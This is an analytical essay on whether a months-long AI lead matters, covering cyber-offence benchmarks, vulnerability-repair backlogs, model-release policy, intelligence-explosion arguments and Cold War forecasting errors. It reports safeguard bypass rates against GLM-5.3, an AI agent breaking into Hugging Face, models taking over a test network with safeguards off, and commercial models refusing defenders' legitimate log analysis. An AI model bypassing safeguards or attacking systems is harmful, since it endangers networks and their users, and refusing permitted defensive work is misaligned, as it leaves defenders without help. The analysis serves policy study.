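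Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, claimed on 14 August that its new model, GLM-5.3, had nearly caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5. By Zhipu's own unverified figures, GLM-5.3 found and confirmed flaws slightly more often than Mythos 5, at 84.5 per cent against 83.8. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 such tasks in a six-hour test while Mythos 5 completed 247, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Zhipu planned to release the model about two weeks later, after strengthening its safeguards.

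| Model | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | Zhipu |

The two scores for GLM-5.2 differ by three points, so a small difference between testers' scores means little. If Zhipu's figure is about right, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview on this test.

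Anthropic thinks the head start ended with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had reason to describe the model as dangerous, but CAISI had also examined GLM-5.3 by 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

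On that reading, the release gap between Mythos Preview and an open equivalent was about five months, within Strait's range. On a stricter reading, the gap is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If Barry counts back from GLM-5.3's release, that means February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would then be similar in kind to Mythos Preview but not quite as good.

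On either reading, some attackers may have had such a model sooner, if a government stole one or trained its own in secret.

### How long attackers need to use a model

The time needed to use a lead may be short. On 1 December, UK AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had built with strong protections and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in every completed run, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but needed 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model only a few months older, failed every time.

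This is close to the experiment a defence ministry would need, with an older and a newer model attempting the same task. A few months of progress raised the success rate from zero to 100 per cent. The comparison is also the best evidence here that a short lead can change a result, not only its cost.

The result might not carry over to a real organisation. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network to stop an attack. A mistake in the test's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

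If use times do fall from months to days, they will give defenders little extra time. In the earlier example, a use time of one day would leave defenders with only their two months of early access, or with no head start if attackers got the model on the same day.

### What defenders did with the time

The organisations with early access found flaws much faster than before. In their first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 they rated serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

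Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, came much more slowly. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) preserves Anthropic's count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic said that many of its reports were recent and that more repairs would follow. Projects went on to repair about 100 flaws a month, but Anthropic was sending over 600 new reports a month, so the number of unrepaired flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate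 of repair, projects would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. That average can include only flaws already repaired, which are bound to be the quicker ones. Between May and November, projects repaired about 3 per cent of the open reports each month, which suggests a much longer wait. If every report had the same chance of repair each month, the average wait would be about 30 months.

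The true figure for dangerous flaws probably lies between two weeks and 30 months. Maintainers presumably repair the worst flaws first, and some of the reports are wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. The counts also cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that the company found many duplicates before the November update and stopped counting them, so the counts from the two dates are not strictly comparable.

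Outsiders have had trouble checking even these figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic reported 421 repairs in early September, but its public list of individual flaws showed only 202. Among the flaws that maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than projects had repaired, and so doubted its claim that over 90 per cent of the flaws were real. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it only edits the details.

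Companies that repair their own code do so faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as the open-source projects had by then. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. For those companies, being able to repair flaws quickly mattered more than early access to the best model.

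Anthropic could also have used the time to report flaws it already knew about. By November outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws, but fewer than a third had reached the people who could repair them. Some of the others were duplicates or not worth repairing. For the rest, Anthropic blames a shortage of people to write and send the reports. In July the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which checks flaws that AI has found and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement included no repair times.

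None of this measures how much safer anyone became. A repair protects only users who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations. It also hasn't published how many of the 10,000 flaws from the first month its partners repaired. Even a complete count would not show how many of those flaws an attacker would otherwise have found and used. At least 18 had a repair before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws.

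### Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Anthropic could have decided differently. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four options: keep control of the model indefinitely, give it to selected defenders first and release it openly later, release it openly at once with safeguards, or release it openly with almost none. Open release here means publishing the weights.

The model has three kinds of users. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as governments and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, distil it or wait for a foreign equivalent. *Opportunistic attackers* have few of these options and mostly use whatever is public. *Distributed defenders* are the many companies and volunteers who maintain software. They too may have no substitute for a model they can't get.

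Withholding a model delays only those who lack a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders about 1.43 years. Both times are exponentially distributed, so those still without a substitute have the same chance of finding one each month. After a year of withholding, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack one. Releasing the model then would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. But it would also give access to nearly all the opportunistic attackers, so the fact that adversaries find substitutes sooner than defenders is not enough to justify open release.

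Giving defenders early access works only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start. The chance that a repair is in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders beat the adversaries given unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the public release. Commey's formula assumes that attackers can use a model as soon as they have it, so it corresponds to the three-times comparison with a use time of zero.

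The table applies the formula to adversaries who take six months on average, roughly the time it took for GLM-5.3 to follow Mythos Preview.

| Average repair time | Chance of repair in time with a two-month head start | With a six-month head start | With no public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months | 42% | 63% | 67% |
| 12 months | 13% | 26% | 33% |
| 30 months | 5% | 12% | 17% |

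If repairs take a year, tripling the head start raises the chance from 13 to 26 per cent. Cutting the repair time to three months raises the chance to 42 per cent without any extra delay. A company that withholds a model to protect people may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by withholding it longer.

Commey then adds up the benefits and harms of each policy. Immediate open release with few safeguards does best if opportunistic misuse is very low, and open release with safeguards if misuse is moderate. At higher levels of misuse, giving selected defenders the model first beats both, because the delay prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. It also beats permanent control as long as the many other defenders can do useful work once they get the model. Permanent control is best if misuse would be severe, adversaries are slow to find substitutes, and the selected defenders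 are quick and cover enough of the software at risk.

In the baseline, early access for defenders is the best option, with a head start of almost 21 months. But its advantage over immediate release with safeguards is small, and Commey warns against treating the length as a recommendation. The inputs are assumptions, and across 2,048 combinations of them, open release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, early access in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and release with few safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control, for example, was best in 8 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones.

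The Mythos release fits the model imperfectly. Anthropic never published the weights, so the head start ended with another company's release. The first partners maintain software that billions of people use, which is a reason to choose them. But many open-source maintainers had no access and received only reports, and some received so many that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Commey also points out that a company earns money from restricted access whether or not the restriction improves security, so its preference is a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

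Safeguards can delay defenders as well. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left more than 17,000 recorded events for its security team to analyse. The team first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack material. It then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed the response, and Commey lists that kind of delay among six unmeasured quantities that a release decision needs.

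## Whether a short lead could become permanent

In the cases so far, a lead stopped mattering once the rival caught up or found a way to counter it. The fifth premise, that the effect outlasts the lead, therefore needs a reason why AI would be different. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known reason in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and build better systems, which would speed up the research further. In such an *intelligence explosion*, a rival a few months behind would soon face systems far more capable than its own. The leader could use them to invent weapons that no rival could resist, and then stop anyone else from catching up.

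Aschenbrenner is most confident that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He also writes that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and finds versions of it in the writings of Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The paper also quotes a pitch deck, which TechCrunch reported in 2023, where Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Those models now exist, but there is little sign of such a lead yet. Chinese developers are still about half a year behind, and no model since GPT-4 has stayed in first place for much more than three months.

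### What a decisive strategic advantage is

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025): an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". This means much more than "decisive" ordinarily does, since a lead could decide a war over one island without giving the winner power over anyone else.

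A country could also have such an advantage and not use it. Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to gain one when only it had atomic weapons, yet it did not take over the world. He uses the word *singleton* for a world with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A lead becomes permanent only if its holder creates something like a singleton.

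Bostrom expected the outcome to depend on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects will advance together. He thought either outcome was possible for anything in between, and a lead of six months matters most in that range.

### Six months at ten times the speed

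One common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a follower six months behind is one and a half doublings behind, a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. When the leader's model can do a 16-hour task, the follower's can do one of just under six hours.

Suppose the leader's research suddenly runs ten times as fast, and the follower's speeds up by the same factor when it reaches the same level six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

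| Speed of the leader's research | Progress in six months, at the old pace | Ratio of task lengths when the follower speeds up too |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 8 |
| Five times | 2.5 years | about 180 |
| Ten times | 5 years | about 33,000 |

The last ratio is too large to take literally. It would turn a 16-hour task into one that takes a person 250 years of full-time work, and no test of such tasks could exist. But the table shows why the argument depends so heavily on how much research speeds up. If the pace only doubles, the follower starts its own acceleration a year's progress behind, a bad but familiar position.

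Faster research does not by itself make the lead permanent. Once both sides are working at ten times the old pace, the follower reaches each level six months after the leader, just as before. If progress hits a limit, the follower reaches it six months later and the gap disappears. Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine's claim that any gap "could only grow" once AI does the research. The gap in capability can grow if research keeps getting faster, but a follower on the same path stays six months behind. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use those six months to stop the follower.

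### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is speeding up AI development by delegating a growing share of it to AI systems. It also says that no AI system can yet design its own successor unaided, and that such a system is "not inevitable".

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback would have to be for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more staff or chips. In recent years, AI companies roughly tripled their research effort every year, and their algorithms became about three times as efficient, meaning they needed a third of the computing power to reach the same capability as the year before. So for progress to sustain itself, each tripling of efficiency has to produce models good enough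 to triple research effort on their own.

A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. For seven points to triple research effort, each point has to raise it by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. They start from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on how fast engineers worked. Since then Claude's score has risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4/16, or about 0.087 per point. The strength of the whole loop is then

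return on research effort × effort gained per point × points gained from efficiency = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56,

where 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The loop sustains itself if the result is above one.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. The table applies the same formula to these figures, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

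| Yearly gain in efficiency | Loop strength if AI makes researchers 1.4 times as fast | If twice as fast | If four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop exceeds one only when the two most favourable inputs are combined. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each would add about 17 per cent, which is already above the threshold.

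Other evidence suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared AI with its own researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that its staff find AI very useful. It also means that OpenAI is putting much more effort into research, so its research should speed up somewhat even if the feedback is weak.

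Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 refers to the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", and the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is the most direct evidence against an explosion so far, though it comes from the company's own measurements and does not rule out a smaller speed-up, for example 50 per cent. It also does not show whether the feedback loop is about to become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying.

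An acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that part's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and the acceleration would end there. Nathan Lambert expects many such obstacles. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that adding more AI agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

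The most discussed obstacle is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times as fast. If the same rule holds on a smaller scale, a tenfold speed-up would take about 140 times the talent. Limited computing power slows an explosion but doesn't rule it out, since six months at 25 times the old pace would still bring twelve and a half years of progress.

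Two of the economists behind the 9 per cent figure call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration and say that none of the arguments for it stopping early is overwhelming. The evidence suggests that AI research was not sustaining its own acceleration in late 2026, but we can infer little from it about 2028.

### From better models to military power

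Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a large lead in military technology can do. He puts the coalition's lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years and notes that the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Based on simulations, Biddle attributes much of this difference to Iraqi mistakes that a competent enemy might not make, so the war is a weaker example than it looks.

The Gulf War example also fits a lead of years much better than one of months. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the two sides in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal only five years. For six months to equal 20 to 30 years, military research would have to run 40 to 60 times as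 fast as it does now.

New designs are also of little use until somebody builds them. American weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver. Suppose four of those years go on research and design, and eight on testing, production and training. Doing the research and design ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.4 years. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will take over the factories too, so the leader's economy may grow by tens of per cent a year. But at 30 per cent a year, six months of extra growth makes an economy only 14 per cent larger. He allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead of the others.

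For a lead of months, his argument therefore relies on weapons that need little industry, namely hacking that shuts down the enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. Hacking is the most plausible of these. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and a hacking tool, unlike a drone swarm or a pathogen, can be tested against copies of real software within minutes.

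Even so, the leader would have to deal with its rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles in advance, and interceptors could stop the rest. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. At that rate three get through, which a country can survive if they carry conventional warheads. Few governments would start a war if they expected three nuclear warheads to hit them.

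Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons, and the leader can stop each with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the leader would have to stop each weapon with a probability of 99.9 per cent. This calculation assumes that the chance of stopping one weapon is independent of the others. But a method for finding submarines might find all of them or none, and the leader could not rehearse the attack on the real target to find out which.

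### Whether rivals would wait

A rival that believed Aschenbrenner's argument would have strong reason to act before the leader got too far ahead. Aschenbrenner himself warns that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He also thinks China could easily steal the leading models under current security, use them to start its own intelligence explosion, and perhaps move faster by being less cautious.

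Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree about theft, reporting that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Getting to level four or five would probably take longer than a few months. A thief who can use a stolen model within two months of its completion is at most two months behind, however long its own researchers would have needed to build one. But if AI progress is ten times faster than before, a two-month lag still equals 20 months of progress at the old pace.

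The thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools its chips in one national project with 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent. China steals algorithms and finished models but still stays three to six months behind. Without pooling, a stolen model would help China much less, because each Chinese company has only a small share of the country's chips.

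A rival who steals nothing can still learn from released models. In the earlier example, the leader was six points ahead and gained one point a month, and about 80 per cent of the follower's progress came from drafting. If the leader's research ran ten times as fast and the follower's own research did not speed up at all, the gap would grow towards 74 points. At the leader's new speed, that is a lag of about seven and a half months, a little longer than the original six.

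This assumes that drafting keeps closing the same share of the gap every month, which favors the follower, because a leader in the middle of an explosion might release nothing. Without drafting, the gap would grow by almost ten points a month, with no upper limit, for as long as the follower's research stayed slow. Whether the lead becomes permanent may therefore depend as much on the leader's secrecy as on the speed of its research.

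But secrecy can also slow the leader. The AI Futures Project expects many researchers to quit if their employer moves them to a military base and takes away their phones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which improvements that organisations share can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. A company that cut itself off from the others might therefore lose the feedback that was speeding it up.

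Sabotage might erase a short lead even if it only worked temporarily. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any project that nears a decisive strategic advantage, first by covert sabotage and cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this could hold back AI permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving, and they worry that better security would leave missiles as the only option. But an attack that shut down the leader's main data centres for six months might be enough to erase a six-month lead.

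### No single step to dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption, held by many people who want to race, that some future model would dominate every weaker one. They suggest that there may be no capability level at which a country would dominate a rival one level below. A country at level 30 might dominate a country at level 15, but not one at level 29. Reaching a level first would then matter little unless the rival was far behind.

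This is a good reply to the claim that every month counts at today's pace. If each level is one doubling of task length, a six-month lag is one and a half levels. But if the leader's progress sped up tenfold, it would be 15 levels ahead by the time the follower began to speed up, the same distance as in their example. The gap would then be large even though each step is small, because the leader would have taken so many of them.

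They anticipate this objection and answer that a country can use a decisive strategic advantage only if it stays in control of its AI. A faster intelligence explosion gives developers less time to make each new system safe, which makes them more likely to lose control. In that case no country dominates the others, because the AI has escaped every country's control or caused a disaster.

That is a strong argument against starting an intelligence explosion on purpose, but a weaker argument that a short lead can't become permanent. A leader with a one in three chance of losing control still has a two in three chance of keeping it, and its rivals would be badly off either way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that these doubts should "modestly lower" the expected benefit of winning a race, and they accept that none of the doubts is conclusive.

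Aschenbrenner argues from the other side but has a similar worry. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin and might win only a pyrrhic victory. So even in his view, a lead of a few months is dangerous for the country that has it.

### Ahead for two years and still second

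Gan's leader-follower model, used earlier to estimate catch-up time, includes the feedback that Aschenbrenner describes. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the top of this scale as at the bottom. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second. By Gan's equations, a rival six months behind would have covered only 29 per cent of the scale when the leader finished.

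Yet in the same model, a country can be ahead for a long time and gain nothing from it. Suppose the two countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly keeps working. It catches up after 12 months and then stays ahead for more than two years. The leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and still reaches the top of the scale before the follower, in month 39.6.

This happens because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front. Its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. The leader's stock of chips has kept growing, so the leader moves very fast when it restarts.

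If a country wins by reaching the top of the scale first, the follower's two years in front made no difference. They could have been decisive if the follower was able to use its better model along the way, for example to break into the leader's laboratories or disable its data centres. The leader might then never have restarted. In analysing when an agreement would hold, Gan assumes that falling behind is itself a serious loss, and acknowledges that this loss does not come from the model of AI progress.

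Aschenbrenner's argument has the same ambiguity. He describes a race in which only reaching superintelligence first matters, but he also thinks a leader could use hacking or sabotage to stop its rivals before then. A lead of a few months today does not guarantee that the leader will get there first, so anyone who relies on that outcome has to show that it will happen. An appeal to hacking or sabotage would instead require a specific operation that would stop the rival for good.

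### Signs that the exception has begun

If a lead had started to compound, some of the steps in the argument would have left evidence. The table compares that evidence with the situation in late 2026.

| What to measure | Late 2026 | Sign of a compounding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per point on Epoch's index | Roughly 9% on average | Well over 15%, measured in controlled trials |
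| Growth of the best score | About a point a month | Several points a month without faster growth in staff or chips |
| First place on the index | Changes every few months | One developer stays first, and its margin grows with each release |
| Calendar lag of the best Chinese model | Six to seven months | Lag keeps growing, even after new Chinese releases |
| Time to deliver a major weapon | Over 12 years | New designs in service within months |

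No single row is enough to show that a short lead is becoming permanent, since scores could grow faster because of more chips, and China's lag could lengthen because of export controls. The weapons row would matter most for a decisive strategic advantage, but it would probably change last.

The scores may also react too slowly to give a useful warning. If progress doubled from one point a month to two, the best model would be only three points above the old trend after three months, which is about the margin of error for a single score. After six months it would be six points above, which is easier to see, but a six-month lead would already be over. Measurements inside the companies could show a change earlier. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending between people and computing power, and what share of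 their technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest randomised trials in which some researchers get a better model than others.

Companies will be reluctant to publish some of this, and a company in the middle of an explosion would have the most to hide. Outside reviewers can see more than the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic shared some unpublished results from its own monitoring for signs of faster AI research. A government that wanted early warning would need the same access to every leading developer, including access to unreleased models.

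## Making a forecast and checking it afterwards

An official who says that a three-month delay would endanger the country is making a prediction that people could check. They seldom do, because it usually comes without a date, a probability or an observable outcome. Two American forecasts from the early Cold War were definite enough to check. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have large numbers of long-range missiles years earlier than it did, and to have its first atomic bomb years later.

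### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, in December American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototypes ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 the forecast had grown to 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. A CIA paper (1959) gives 1962 as the more likely year for 500.

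The agencies then began to count only missiles on launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Middle of | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
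| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Soviet Union still had fewer than 100 launchers in the middle of 1963, so the forecast that it would have 100 missiles in 1960 was about three years early.

The analysts had little evidence. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied Soviet missiles, reported that nobody had yet identified a launch site. That spring a working group examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so there might have been missiles in the rest of it. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and the flights ended.

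Satellite photographs settled the question. The Corona programme returned its first usable photographs in August 1960 and its first pictures of an ICBM site in December. Photographs from June and July 1961 showed two missile complexes, and that September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Other evidence supported the lower estimate. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and America, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. A fatal explosion at Tyuratam also turned out to involve a new missile, which suggested the Soviet Union was not relying on the old one.

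The old missile, the SS-6, used extremely cold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few. American analysts saw it fly repeatedly and assumed that a country that kept testing a missile would deploy it widely. In 1959 they had also accepted Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's claim that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs.

They did notice some warnings. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel rightly concluded that this was not a crash programme, yet it still thought there could be 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Inlow estimated that building a force that size would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

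The forecasts also matched the interests of the people who made them. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force ran America's bombers and ICBMs, so it stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate supported the services' short-term interests, though their history comes from the CIA, which was itself in dispute with the Air Force. Interests can't explain the whole error, because even the Army and Navy expected more than twice as many missiles as the Soviet Union had.

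According to the CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), people compared estimates of Soviet programmes with the missiles that the United States was planning to build. This mismatch made the gap look worse.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecast became more precise but less accurate over the next three years of analysis. By July 1948, the analysts thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, and they repeated both dates on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later, nearly four years before the probable date and about ten months before the earliest.

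The analysts started with the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Prewar surveys showed that the country had hardly any rich ore, and the Western powers were buying up supplies elsewhere and restricting equipment exports. The analysts assumed these controls were working, but Soviet miners were already digging usable ore out of the Urals.

Some of the evidence against the forecast was very good. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to produce 60 tons of it. The analysts calculated that this could supply two large reactors, but rejected the idea because, by their own estimate, the Soviet Union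 did not have enough ore.

They explained away other evidence too. In a July 1949 estimate published by the National Security Archive, analysts described a finished Soviet plant that seemed meant to extract plutonium. They suggested they might be misreading the evidence, or that the Soviet Union had built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract.

They also assumed that the Soviet project would go no faster than the American one had. But the Soviet scientists knew a bomb was possible, and they had help from German experts and from spies such as Klaus Fuchs.

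Nobody in Steury's account stood to gain from forecasting a late date for the Soviet bomb, so institutional interest explains less here than it does for the missile forecasts. Inattention is a better explanation, because the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and none was specifically about the bomb.

Two cases are too few to show which direction of error is more common. In both, analysts lacked the fact they most needed (the number of launchers or the amount of ore) and relied on an assumption instead. Forecasters of Chinese AI may repeat the uranium mistake if they predict progress only from China's supply of chips, or the SS-6 mistake if they treat every impressive Chinese demonstration as a capability in military use. It also helps to ask what the forecaster would gain if people believed the forecast. AI companies that want lighter regulation benefit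 if the lead looks short and valuable, and so do officials who want larger budgets.

### A three-month delay in seven steps

A forecast about a release gap can start with an outcome and then follow the five premises. Suppose a government asks a company to hold back a new model for three months, and the delay also applies to the country's defence ministry, which would use the model to protect its network. The probabilities below are invented, except one in the last step, which comes from a survey.

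1. *Name the outcome and the date.* Here the outcome is that a foreign government's hackers steal secret files from the ministry within two years of the planned release. The forecast is how much the delay adds to the chance of this, compared with releasing the model on time.

2. *Estimate the lead, with a range.* Suppose the lead is about six and a half months, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between three and ten months and a 10 per cent chance that it is shorter than three. The chance that the rival has no equal model at any time during the delay is then 0.9.

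3. *Subtract adoption time.* If the ministry takes 11 months longer than the rival to bring a model into routine use, its expected fielding lead is 6.5 − 11 = −4.5 months. Adoption times vary a lot, however. With the standard deviation of 8.5 months used earlier for the difference between two armies' lags, the ministry would still be first about 30 per cent of the time, which gives 0.3.

4. *Estimate the chance of an occasion.* The delay costs the ministry up to three months' use of the model. If hackers make a serious attempt to break in twice a year on average, the chance of at least one attempt in three months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.4.

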